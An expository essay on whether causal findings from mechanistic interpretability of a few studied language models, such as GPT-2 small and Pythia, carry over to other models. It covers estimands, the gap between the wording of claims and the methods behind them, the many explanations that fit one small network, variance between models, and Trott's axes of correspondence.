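# Transporting causal findings from one studied model to other language models

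## Why findings about a few models are used to speak of others

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that such work must deal with the network's internal parts and support causal claims by interventions, which means deliberately changing those parts to see how the output changes. Much of the research concerns language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Each experiment runs on one or a few trained networks, called the studied models. Researchers often extend the conclusion to other networks, called the target models, on which nobody has repeated the full experiment. The extended conclusion may well be right, but it needs a reason. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic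 Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when extending a conclusion is justified.

In a typical case, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined what a language model does when its prompt contradicts a fact from its training. The team worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They gave it prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model had to supply the next word. It favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts, although it completed all of the same sentences correctly when the false statement was absent. The team traced most of the resistance to copying to two of the model's 144 attention heads, components explained below. When they multiplied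 one number inside each of those heads by five, the share of prompts in which the model favoured the true answer rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model from an openly released research family, altering three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. The paper's subtitle, *Tracing How Language Models Handle Facts and Counterfactuals*, refers to language models in general.

The evidence in Ortu and colleagues' paper comes from two networks, but its subtitle refers to language models in general. They are more careful than most. They point out that most earlier studies used GPT-2 alone, concede that GPT-2 small is far smaller than current models, and leave it to future work whether the result extends to those. They chose GPT-2 small because other interpretability researchers use it most, which makes results easy to compare but has no bearing on whether the network is typical. *Characterizing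 Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) also refers to language models in general, though its analysis of individual heads used two Pythia models and GPT2-xl.

A replication shows how the description of a finding can affect what people expect of other models. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiments and got mostly the same numbers. But when the prompt contained a true statement, the heads worked against copying that too, so they seem to reduce copying in general, whether or not the statement is true. Someone who applied the original description to a new model would have expected strengthening the matching heads to make it more truthful. Under the second description, the same change would also make the model disregard correct information in its prompt. The replication also found that the heads'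 effect varied with the subject matter, and that this specialisation was more pronounced in the larger model.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. The vector then passes through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 32 in Pythia-6.9B). Each layer adds two things to it, the output of an attention block and the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. In the notation of Ortu and colleagues, leaving out the token's position,

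$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $x^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the contribution of attention and $m^{l}$ that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the prediction.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" produce different activations, while the parameters stay the same for both.

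An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it gives the tokens up to that point weights that sum to 1, and brings over information from each token in proportion to its weight. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-2 small has to name a country's capital, head L9H8 (head 8 of layer 9) moves the country's name to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.

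A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in a model's activations that represents some property of the text. For example, if the activations point strongly in a certain direction whenever the text is about the colour blue, and hardly at all otherwise, that direction is a candidate feature for blue. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection.

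A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a function. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Ada Quill" occurs early in a text and "Ada" appears again, the circuit raises the score of "Quill". It needs at least two attention heads. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, and an induction head uses that record to find the token that followed "Ada" last time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists head 4.11 of GPT-2 small as a previous-token head and heads 5.1 and 5.5 as induction heads. "Mechanism" is a broader term that covers both circuits and features. It means the internal causal process that produces a behaviour, at any level of description.

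Research in this field relies mostly on three interventions. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero. When Ortu and colleagues ablated the two attention heads they were studying in GPT-2 small, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inserting an activation from the run on "the capital of Italy is" into the run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, the patched component carried information about which country was meant. The test can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer has to be a city.

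Steering adds a vector, called a steering vector, to a network's activations while it generates text. Adding the direction for blue from the example above should make blue things appear more often in the text. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that successfully steers one model may not transfer to another.

### What counts as one model

Names like "GPT-2" are too imprecise for questions about transfer. Trott instead uses the model instance, written $m_{A,\theta,D}$, which is a system with a particular architecture $A$, set of starting parameters $\theta$ and training dataset $D$. The architecture is the design, including the number of layers and heads. A number called the seed determines the starting parameters, which are the network's random values before training. Two networks that differ in any of the three are different instances, even if they share a design and write equally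 good English.

After the first long phase of training on text, developers of present-day chatbots train the network further to follow instructions, converse and decline some requests. This post-training can change the network's mechanisms or how it uses them. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that further training improves capabilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, and other work in which it masked a capability that simple changes to the model restored. Two products built on one base model should therefore count as two instances.

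*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a reason to count every seed separately. The study compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five networks of the same size that a Stanford project had trained from different seeds, and searched each one for the smallest set of attention heads that was sufficient by a fixed threshold. OpenAI's network needed three heads, while the Stanford networks each needed two. Random starting values alone cannot explain this difference, because the Stanford networks also scale their attention differently and had their own training recipe, and all five needed the same number of heads. But all six networks are called GPT-2 small, so a statement about the size of "the" circuit in GPT-2 small would be false of some of them.

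In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives an invented example in which a researcher finds that attention heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the tiny model Pythia-14M keep track of noun phrases, linking "quick" and "brown" to "fox". There is basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do this if the model were trained again from a new seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The finding as written therefore applies to only one network. A claim that holds more widely would have to be looser, such as that some heads do this job, perhaps at a similar depth or from a similar point in training. Trott sorts such looser claims into five "axes of correspondence".

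### Which models researchers open up, and why

To intervene on a model, researchers must read and overwrite its activations, which requires access to its parameters. This restricts most of them to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Small models also take little compute to run thousands of times. Some questions require more than the finished network. Each of the four Pythia sizes that Trott studied (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) comes in nine versions trained on the same data from different random seeds, along with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. Most models have no such material available.

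Sharkey and colleagues compare the situation with biology, where much of what scientists know comes from a few heavily studied species such as the fruit fly and the mouse. They list what a good "model organism" for interpretability would have: open source code, low cost, a training process that others can repeat on published data, several training seeds, and similarity to a broad range of systems. They say researchers have so far made do with networks, including GPT-2, that meet only some of these criteria. Most of the criteria concern convenience, and researchers can check them by looking at what the developer released. Only representativeness justifies conclusions about other models, and checking it requires studying those models.

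Sometimes the whole argument is a comparison with laboratory animals. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to the guinea pigs and white mice of biology and holds that experiments on it transfer easily to most large language models because they share its general architecture. The same passage defends the choice of a small model by saying that far more powerful ones could get by on memory alone and so would give less obvious results, which is a reason to expect the finding not to transfer.

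*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is more cautious. It includes GPT-2 small because many people have studied it, alongside three larger open models of up to 8 billion parameters, but warns that GPT-2 small "may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms" than models trained on more data. It also says that a model should perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so. However typical a small model such as GPT-2 small may be, studying it will not reveal the mechanism for a task it cannot do.

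The models people most want to know about are often closed. Their developers sell access to the outputs but keep the parameters private, so outside researchers cannot ablate or patch anything inside them. A developer's own staff can, but their tools have limits. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million candidate features, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Outside researchers have to reason from open models to closed ones or go without an account of the mechanism.

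### Individual cases and general laws

Whether a finding needs to hold in other models depends on the purpose of the research. Trott distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. The terms come from psychology, and Trott cites a 1953 article by Samuel Beck on the study of personality. A map of the attention heads that track noun phrases in one copy of Pythia-14M is idiographic, and it can be complete and correct even if other networks work differently. The claim "Language models track noun phrases with dedicated heads" is nomothetic. Researchers who infer it from one model are treating that model as a sample from a population, so they have to ask which population and how well the model represents it.

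Cognitive science has long had trouble generalising from its samples, having relied too heavily on English speakers from Western industrialised countries. The problem is more fundamental for language models, because companies and laboratories trained the existing ones for their own commercial or research purposes, and hardly anyone tried to cover the range of possible designs. Even a study of every existing model would therefore lack a representative sample of possible models, some of which will be built next year.

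Trott accepts that generalisation would be no concern if interpretability researchers were content with an idiographic field, one that explains individual models, but he says the field does not behave this way. He points to a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on circuits in image networks. They wrote that if different networks learn the same features and circuits (the universality hypothesis), researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If networks mostly do not, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

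This is hard to dispute as a description of the field's ambitions, but it does not show that the ambitions are sound. Someone who has to decide whether one particular system is safe to release has a legitimate idiographic aim. But a researcher who takes the idiographic view has to keep to it throughout the paper, so even the title would refer to how GPT-2 small handles facts and counterfactuals. And even the person judging a single system will soon face the question of whether findings transfer. Barez and colleagues note that when a developer updates a model after deployment, earlier evaluations describe a snapshot that is no longer running. The updated version is a new target model, and one must either repeat the analysis or have grounds for thinking that it carries over.

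If software could quickly find the circuits in any new network, researchers would not need to guess about networks they have not examined, but only parts of this work are automatic so far. Software can extract millions of candidate features from a large model without supervision, propose circuits, and have a language model describe what it finds. These outputs are still far from a finished explanation. For example, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Sharkey and colleagues discuss, identifies the components involved in a task that a researcher has already defined, but does not determine what each component does. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that fully automating the existing procedures would still not produce satisfactory explanations, and Barez and colleagues held a year later that human judgement remains essential.

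Trott argues that even if these problems went away, a theory of generalisability would be worth having, because it would explain what makes two networks alike or different, and because researchers with circuit maps of thousands of networks would need some vocabulary for comparing them. Both points seem right, but they make the theory useful for organising results more than for inferring anything about an unexamined network. Inference is needed for a simpler reason, which is that researchers can't access every model. Automated tools need access to a model's activations, as other tools do, so outsiders cannot run them on a closed model, and nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. Anyone with a question about the mechanisms of either has to start from what researchers have found in other networks.

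## What an intervention on one model establishes

The same results can fit two descriptions that lead to different expectations about the next model. The heads that Ortu and colleagues studied, for example, might have been suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copying in general. Anyone applying a finding to another model therefore has to know which quantity the researchers measured, in which model, on which prompts, and after what change to the model's activations or components.

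In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often leave their estimand unstated and should use the vocabulary of causal inference to state it. The estimand, the central term in that vocabulary, is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The formal conditions for transporting an effect between populations also start from an estimand.

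### Three questions about a sentiment direction

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, covers whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether B would have turned out differently in one particular case if A had been different.

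A direction for sentiment makes a harmless example. Suppose researchers give a model some film reviews, record the activations $h(x)$ at layer 12 for each review $x$, and fit a probe, a simple classifier that guesses from the activations whether the review is positive. Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe of this sort that is right 92% of the time on new texts. The estimand is

$$A = P_{x \sim p}\big(g(h(x)) = c(x)\big),$$

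where $p$ is the distribution of reviews, $g$ the probe's guess and $c(x)$ the correct label. A high value means that one can read sentiment off layer 12. It leaves open whether the later layers make any use of it. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elazar and others, who found no correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much that property matters to the model's task.

To reach the second rung, the researchers have to change something. They might add a sentiment vector $v$ to the activations with strength $\alpha$, let the model continue the text, and score each continuation $y$ as positive ($s(y)=1$) or not ($s(y)=0$). The estimand is then the average change,

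$$\tau(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[s(y) \mid do(h := h + \alpha v)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[s(y)\big].$$

Pearl's symbol $do$ marks a value that the experimenter imposes rather than one that the network computes. If $\tau$ is clearly above zero, adding $v$ makes the output more positive at this layer and strength, for prompts like these. A different strength or kind of prompt gives a different $\tau$.

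For a counterfactual, take a single prompt $x_0$ to which the model wrote a gloomy continuation. Would that continuation have been cheerful if layer 12 had held the activations $h'$ instead? The estimand belongs to that one run:

$$s\big(y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)\big) - s\big(y(x_0)\big).$$

An average effect doesn't show how the vector changed individual continuations. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations were positive without the vector and 60 were positive with it, so that $\tau = 0.2$. The vector could have turned 20 negative continuations positive and left the other 80 as they were. It could also have turned all 60 negative continuations positive and all 40 positive ones negative, in which case "this vector makes the text more positive" is a poor description of what it does.

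Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching alone doesn't reach this third rung. In Pearl's procedure, one infers the unobserved circumstances of the case, makes the change, and then works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. On their view, patching covers only the change. This seems too strict for the network's own output. If the model picks its words without randomness, the prompt and the parameters determine everything, so a rerun with one activation altered gives exactly the output that the network would have produced. The objection is stronger when the question is about sentiment itself, such as what the model would have written "had it taken the review to be positive". A rerun can't determine which activations amount to that or which others would have changed with them, so someone has to decide.

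### What the evidence leaves open

An experiment on the right rung may still be compatible with several answers, so Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state an intervention class and an equivalence class along with the estimand. The intervention class is the set of changes that the claim covers, such as adding $v$ at layer 12 with strengths between 1 and 5. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. An estimand is identifiable when the evidence rules out all but one of its possible values.

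Suppose that nearly all the horror films in the reviews above got bad reviews. A direction that separates good reviews from bad ones might then represent sentiment, genre or a blend of the two. Researchers can still identify the effect of adding $v$ by adding it and observing the result, but they can't identify the effect of changing sentiment alone, even with more reviews of the same kind. This may do no harm in the studied model, because the vector has the same effect whatever it is called. It matters when someone looks for "the sentiment direction" in a target model whose training text included many good reviews of horror films, because the three interpretations lead to different predictions there.

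The remedy is data in which the candidates vary separately. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write up 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles (four tones and four kinds of audience), for a total of 3,536 texts. For each event and style, they subtracted the activations for the bad version from those for the good one, in models from three open families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The average of these differences was a stable sentiment direction. Averages for tone and audience on held-out events pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means identical directions.

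For individual pairs of texts, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference between the good and the bad version. Part of the remainder depended systematically on tone and audience. Both results are correct, but the first is about whether sentiment has a common direction on average, and the second is about how much of the change in a given sentence lies along that direction. "The model represents sentiment as a direction" could refer to either, so anyone checking the claim in a fourth model would need to know which was meant.

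Circuit research has the same gap between the claim and the test. If patching a set of attention heads changes the behaviour, those heads can affect the output. Calling them "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour depends on them and that no other set would produce it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the heads in a run where the behaviour has failed and disrupting them in a run where it succeeds. This helps, but a second set of heads could still pass both tests.

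### How often the wording goes further than the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers on both the rung that the method reaches and the rung that the wording suggests. Activation patching, for example, counts as intervention. A statement that researchers have found "the circuit", or that a head "performs" a task, counts as counterfactual, because readers can take it to mean that nothing else does the task. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) had wording on a higher rung than the method, by one rung in 76 claims and by two in 23.

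The figure is a rough estimate. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original rating under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again from a fixed prompt, and the share with excessive wording ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found 42% in this second rating. Agreement among the seven models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 on the rung of the method but only 0.56 on the rung of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them, mostly to the claim's recorded location in the paper. The 50 papers were also not a random sample.

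The definitions are also inconsistent. The raters' instructions put the verb "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the same paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A paper that fits a probe and writes "the model encodes sentiment" therefore overclaims by two rungs under the instructions but not at all under the checklist. Raters also ignored hedges such as "may encode". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%.

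They ask readers not to take these results as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable, which is fair, since the study looked at phrasing. The results do suggest that a reader often cannot tell from the wording which estimand a paper measured. The score compares only rungs, so it does not measure overreach about other models. A paper could extend its result from GPT-2 to every language model and still score zero, the best possible score.

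### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers think their field should worry less about what is really inside the network and more about whether their methods work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would instead measure progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a goal that cannot be tested directly. Nanda recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or steering, and developing new ones only if those fail. As an example, Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

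On this view, the equivalence class is mostly a distraction. If a vector makes a model's output more positive and keeps doing so on new prompts, it hardly matters whether "sentiment" is the right label for it.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it also holds outside that task. Two internal explanations may predict the same success on the proxy but different results on the real goal, and the proxy result cannot show which one is true. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into a long list of candidate features), which did well on data like their training data and failed when the data changed. They think this failure was to be expected because the training data had not narrowed down which features would generalise.

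This is right about extrapolation, and pragmatists implicitly accept it when they test on new prompts. It is weaker as advice, because guarantees of identifiability rest on assumptions about how the data vary, and somebody has to check those assumptions. Joshi and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether their framework can predict failures in advance. A team with full access to the target model can skip the theory and try the method there. The disagreement matters most when the team lacks that access, because it then has no proxy result from the target and has to rely on understanding why the method worked in the studied model.

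### Many explanations of one small network

Even with complete access to a network and unlimited tests, the usual criteria may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network so small that they could list every candidate explanation. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network might compute XOR by combining two simpler steps, such as "at least one input is 1" and "both are 1", or "only the left input is 1" and "only the right input is 1". An explanation has to state which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

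One of the two usual approaches is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network of a tiny network in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then listed every assignment of logical operations to neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

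Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They test for it causally by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both got perfect scores, and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

The 85 circuits must overlap a good deal, because the whole network has only 18 connections. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because apart from added noise there are just four possible inputs. But when Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on various logical functions, with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the number of explanations increased with network size. The median grew from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network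 had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

One result gives some hope for language models. Networks trained on several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because they had less spare capacity for each. A language model has to learn far more than four functions, but it is also far larger, and nobody can list all the circuits in one to find out which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues concede that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale. That seems reasonable for the criteria they tested, though stricter criteria might leave fewer explanations.

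They also ask whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control the studied network can likewise accept more than one explanation of it. The comparison fails for transfer, because the two formulations agree about every system to which they apply, whereas two explanations of one network are only known to agree about that network. If both algorithms for XOR pass every test in the studied model, the experiment gives no reason to expect one rather than the other in the target model.

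### Prompts and models are separate samples

Even if the estimand is defined exactly and the experiment measures it perfectly, we still don't know how much its value would differ in another model. Using a larger prompt set would do almost nothing to reduce that uncertainty.

The following example is invented. Researchers steer models towards positive text, finding a sentiment vector in each model by the same recipe, and measure how much the vector raises a positivity score. The effect in model $m$ on prompt $i$ is

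$$e_{mi} = \mu + a_m + b_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_m$ the amount by which this model deviates from it and $b_i$ the amount by which this prompt does. All the deviations are independent of one another. Their standard deviation is 0.10 between models and 0.30 between prompts, so prompts vary three times as much.

With 1,000 prompts, the researchers know the mean effect in their studied model to within a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.01$. If they find 0.40, a 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.42, and a paper that reports it will look very precise. Now they use the 0.40 to predict the mean effect in a new model from the same population. The studied model has its own deviation from $\mu$ and so does the new one, and the two add up:

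$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.14.$$

If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the new model runs from about 0.12 to 0.68. Using a million prompts would barely change it, because the prompts contribute only the last and smallest term.

More models help, but less than one might hope. If the researchers test nine, each on its own 1,000 prompts, and use the average, the uncertainty is

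$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + \frac{0.10^2}{9} + \frac{0.01^2}{9}} \approx 0.105.$$

It cannot fall below 0.10, however many models they add, because the new model has its own deviation, which they cannot estimate from other models.

The better reason for testing nine models is to estimate the standard deviation between models, which the example assumed to be 0.10. Researchers who test only one model have no differences from which to estimate it, so they cannot compute the 0.14 or tell whether the true standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.50. Nine models give a loose estimate. If their results have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.07 to 0.19.

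All of this assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the ones tested. That is plausible for a tenth training run of a model that already has nine, as with the small Pythia models, where researchers can measure the differences between seeds directly. It is much less plausible for a commercial chatbot with a different design and training data. The formula also leaves out the possibility that some prompts work unusually well in some models, which would make the effect on a particular prompt harder to predict.

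Du and colleagues' sentiment study used 3,536 texts but only three models, so its sample size for questions about other models is three. When they took activations from the last token of each text, the shared direction accounted for 24% of the squared length of a typical difference in Llama, 19% in Mistral and 30% in Gemma. Du and colleagues steered the tone of generated text only in Llama, so the study provides no measure of how the steering result varies between models.

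## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

A finding about a numbered head, such as the invented example of the noun-phrase heads in Pythia-14M, can't carry over to another network as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The heads run in parallel and the layer sums their outputs, so swapping all the parameters of head 1 with those of head 2 would leave every prediction unchanged. Layers can't be swapped this way because each one reads what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so a layer's number describes its place in the computation.

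For two networks to share a mechanism, something other than the attention head's number has to match. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because every brain is unique, so they compare cells by the genes they express, their connections, their firing patterns and what they seem to do. This practice is Trott's model for the five axes of correspondence along which a finding about one network might carry over to another.

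### Five axes of correspondence

On the functional axis, two circuits correspond if they pass the same functional test, for instance if removing either one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. The claim has the form "all of these models have heads that do X", without specifying where the heads are. Two six-layer networks that both have heads that track noun phrases match in function even if those heads are in layer 2 of one network and layer 5 of the other.

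A positional claim adds the location, as in "heads that do X lie halfway up the network in all of these models". The position can be relative, like "halfway", or absolute, like "layer 3". The difference matters when models vary in depth, because halfway is layer 3 in a six-layer network and layer 12 in a 24-layer one. Knowing the position is of very little use without knowing the function, because every six-layer network has heads in layer 3, whatever they do.

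The developmental axis concerns when a mechanism appears during training, as in "heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training". Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits began to form between 2 billion and 10 billion tokens. Two circuits can therefore form at about the same time and do unrelated jobs.

A relational claim describes how components connect, for example "heads that do X lie in the layer right after heads that do Y". In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 fit this pattern. A 48-layer model with previous-token heads in layer 30 and induction heads in layer 31 would match GPT-2 small in this relation but not in position.

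The configurational axis covers geometric claims of the form "heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space", where weight space has one dimension for every parameter. Researchers could make similar claims about the space of activations. Trott wrote in his essay that he knew of no study that had checked induction heads on this axis. Two networks can fail to match on it for trivial reasons. Swapping head 1 with head 2 doesn't change what the network does, but it moves the network to a different point in weight space, so a comparison would first have to undo such swaps.

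A positional match shows researchers where to look for the heads in a target model, and a developmental match shows them when to look. Only a functional match gives them a reason to expect that removing the heads will have the same effect as in the studied model. Reusing a steering vector from the studied model unchanged also requires a configurational match, meaning that the two models' activation spaces line up.

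### Whether function is enough

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as the same circuit. He notes that in evolution, too, different systems often reach the same goal in different ways. But he holds that the other four axes are still informative. If a circuit forms early in one model and late in another, researchers can ask which difference between the models explains the delay. He also says that two circuits seem more alike when they match in both function and development than when they match in function alone.

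A match in timing and connections makes most sense as evidence that two circuits do the same thing, rather than as part of what they do. Researchers test function on a limited set of prompts, so two circuits that pass the same test may still behave differently on untested prompts. If their timing and connections also match, it is less likely that they passed by coincidence.

Whether two models share a function depends on how finely the function is described. One program might multiply by looking up the answer in a table and another by repeated addition. They share a function if only the answers count, but not if the intermediate steps count too. The level of detail matters for transfer because an intervention changes an intermediate step, and its effect depends on which steps the model uses.

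### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on a very simple component, the head that attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, so 36 networks in all, and examined each at 16 checkpoints. The input was a set of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, he computed

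$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight that the head gives to token $j$ when it processes token $i$. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gives the preceding token weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and took the highest-scoring head in each network at each checkpoint. This gave him one curve per network, showing how strongly its best head attended to the previous token as training went on.

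The curves were very similar. In all four sizes, this kind of attention emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single smooth function of the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all the networks. The mean correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Among networks of different sizes, larger ones matched each other more closely.

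These correlations are easier to obtain than they seem, because a correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores differences in height, and all of these curves stay low, rise once and level off. The early checkpoints are also about a doubling apart, so "the same time" means within a factor of about two. The agreement in timing is still a real regularity, because the rise could have come anywhere in 143,000 steps.

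Position was much less consistent across the networks. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the heads tended only weakly to form in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average. The positional results also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, although the overall pattern of timing stayed the same.

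Size made a modest difference, with larger models having a slightly earlier onset, a steeper slope and a higher peak. Trott defined the onset as the first step at which the curve rose faster than a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. The slope was the rate at which attention increased with the logarithm of the training step, and the peak was the curve's highest value. Part of the difference may come from taking the best head in each network. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M only 24, so the larger model has many more chances to contain one with an extreme score.

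Trott stresses that the experiment measured attention, not causal effect. Attention weights determine which tokens a head reads from, while other parameters determine what it passes on. Two heads could both attend to the previous token, one copying the word's identity and the other recording only whether it was an adjective. Later layers might also not use either head's output. The 36 networks match in the timing of an attention pattern, but they have not yet been shown to match in function. Showing that would require ablating or patching the heads in each network.

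The models also come from one project, with similar designs and the same training data. Trott chose this narrow group reasoning that if findings do not generalise here, they are unlikely to generalise anywhere. The result therefore mainly supports predictions about further seeds of these models.

### Ambiguous words in different seeds

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied something closer to a skill, namely how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Human raters had scored how closely related the two uses of a word were, from 1 to 5, for 504 such pairs of sentences. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the word in each pair. These distances explained 15% of the variance in the human ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M, compared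 with 64% for agreement among people. They also looked for heads that attended from "lamb" back to the word that determines its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly".

Performance jumped at similar checkpoints across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott conclude that one capability may rest on "heterogenous mechanistic solutions" even in models of the same design. They compare this to small biological circuits that produce nearly indistinguishable activity in different ways.

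That conclusion goes further than the result for the nine seeds. A head that does the same job one layer higher may well be the same mechanism in every respect except position. To call the solutions different, one would need evidence that the heads do different things or work differently with other components, and the comparison of seeds covered only attention and performance. The shift in layer does matter in practice, because anyone who identified the layer in one seed and ablated the heads at that layer in another would often miss the relevant head.

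Rivière and Trott did intervene on the main releases of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, and whether the two models' heads functioned alike depended on the test. Both models had heads that attended strongly to the clarifying word in the original sentences. When the researchers inserted a filler phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in Pythia-14M still attended to "friendly", while the other mostly switched to "of". When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", Pythia-14M relied on largely different heads. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clarifying word in all of these cases. So both models have heads that attend to the adjective just before an ambiguous noun, but only the larger model has heads that attend to whatever settles the meaning.

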